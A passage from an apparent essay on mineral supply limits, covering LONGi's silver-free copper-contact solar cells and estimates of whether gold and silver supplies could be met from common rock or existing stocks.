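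LONGi went furthest in production. In July 2026 it started a factory that can make 21 gigawatts of silver-free cells a year, about 3% of world shipments in 2025. A barrier a few nanometres thick keeps the copper alloy out of the silicon. All the contacts are on the back of the cell, so the lines can be wide without blocking light. The company reports an efficiency gain of 0.2 to 0.3 percentage points over its previous process. But LONGi has not published figures for factory yield or long-term outdoor performance, according to pv magazine's *Longi starts 21 GW production of copper-metallized back-contact solar cells*. Panels have to last 25 to 30 years, and copper could spread or corrode too slowly for early tests to detect.

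If the copper contacts last, they remove the silver limit on solar cells without creating much of a copper limit. Even if every cell shipped in 2025 had used ten times as much copper as it did silver, the total would have been about 70,000 tonnes, or 0.3% of the copper mined in a year.

### Gold and silver from ordinary rock

A commenter on Binder's post asked whether it had covered gold and silver, and calculated that obtaining today's output of both from common rock would cost more than the whole economy, which is plausible. Miners produce about 3,600 tonnes of gold a year. Common rock contains 0.004 grams of gold per tonne, so producing the same amount would take 900 billion tonnes of rock, roughly nine times the mass of everything the world now mines, pumps, quarries and harvests in a year. The same rock would contain more than enough silver. If processing cost more than about $130 a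 tonne, the total would exceed the world's annual economic output, and breaking rock down chemically could easily cost that much.

Machines need only a small part of the gold supplied each year. Electronics takes about 270 tonnes a year, mainly for contacts and fine wires that must not corrode, while most of the rest becomes jewellery, bars and coins. Extracting 270 tonnes from ordinary rock, at $130 per tonne of rock, would cost about 7% of the world economy, so manufacturers would look for alternatives first. People already own about 216,000 tonnes of gold. If electronic goods last ten years on average, they contain about 2,700 tonnes, and the existing gold would allow the stock of electronics to double 6.3 times if its owners sold it and factories recycled all of it. Chip makers have also replaced gold with copper in many of the wires that connect a chip to its package.

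The commenter's worry applies better to silver. Industry uses about 20,400 tonnes a year, 58% of total demand. On the same ten-year assumption, goods in use contain about 200,000 tonnes. The 640,000 tonnes of reserves that Li cites would then allow only about two doublings. Halving the silver in each product would add almost one more.

Silver use has been easiest to cut in solar cells. Christensen reports a forecast that other industrial uses, including electric cars and charging equipment, would grow 4.5% in 2026 to about 15,300 tonnes, despite silver's record price in January.
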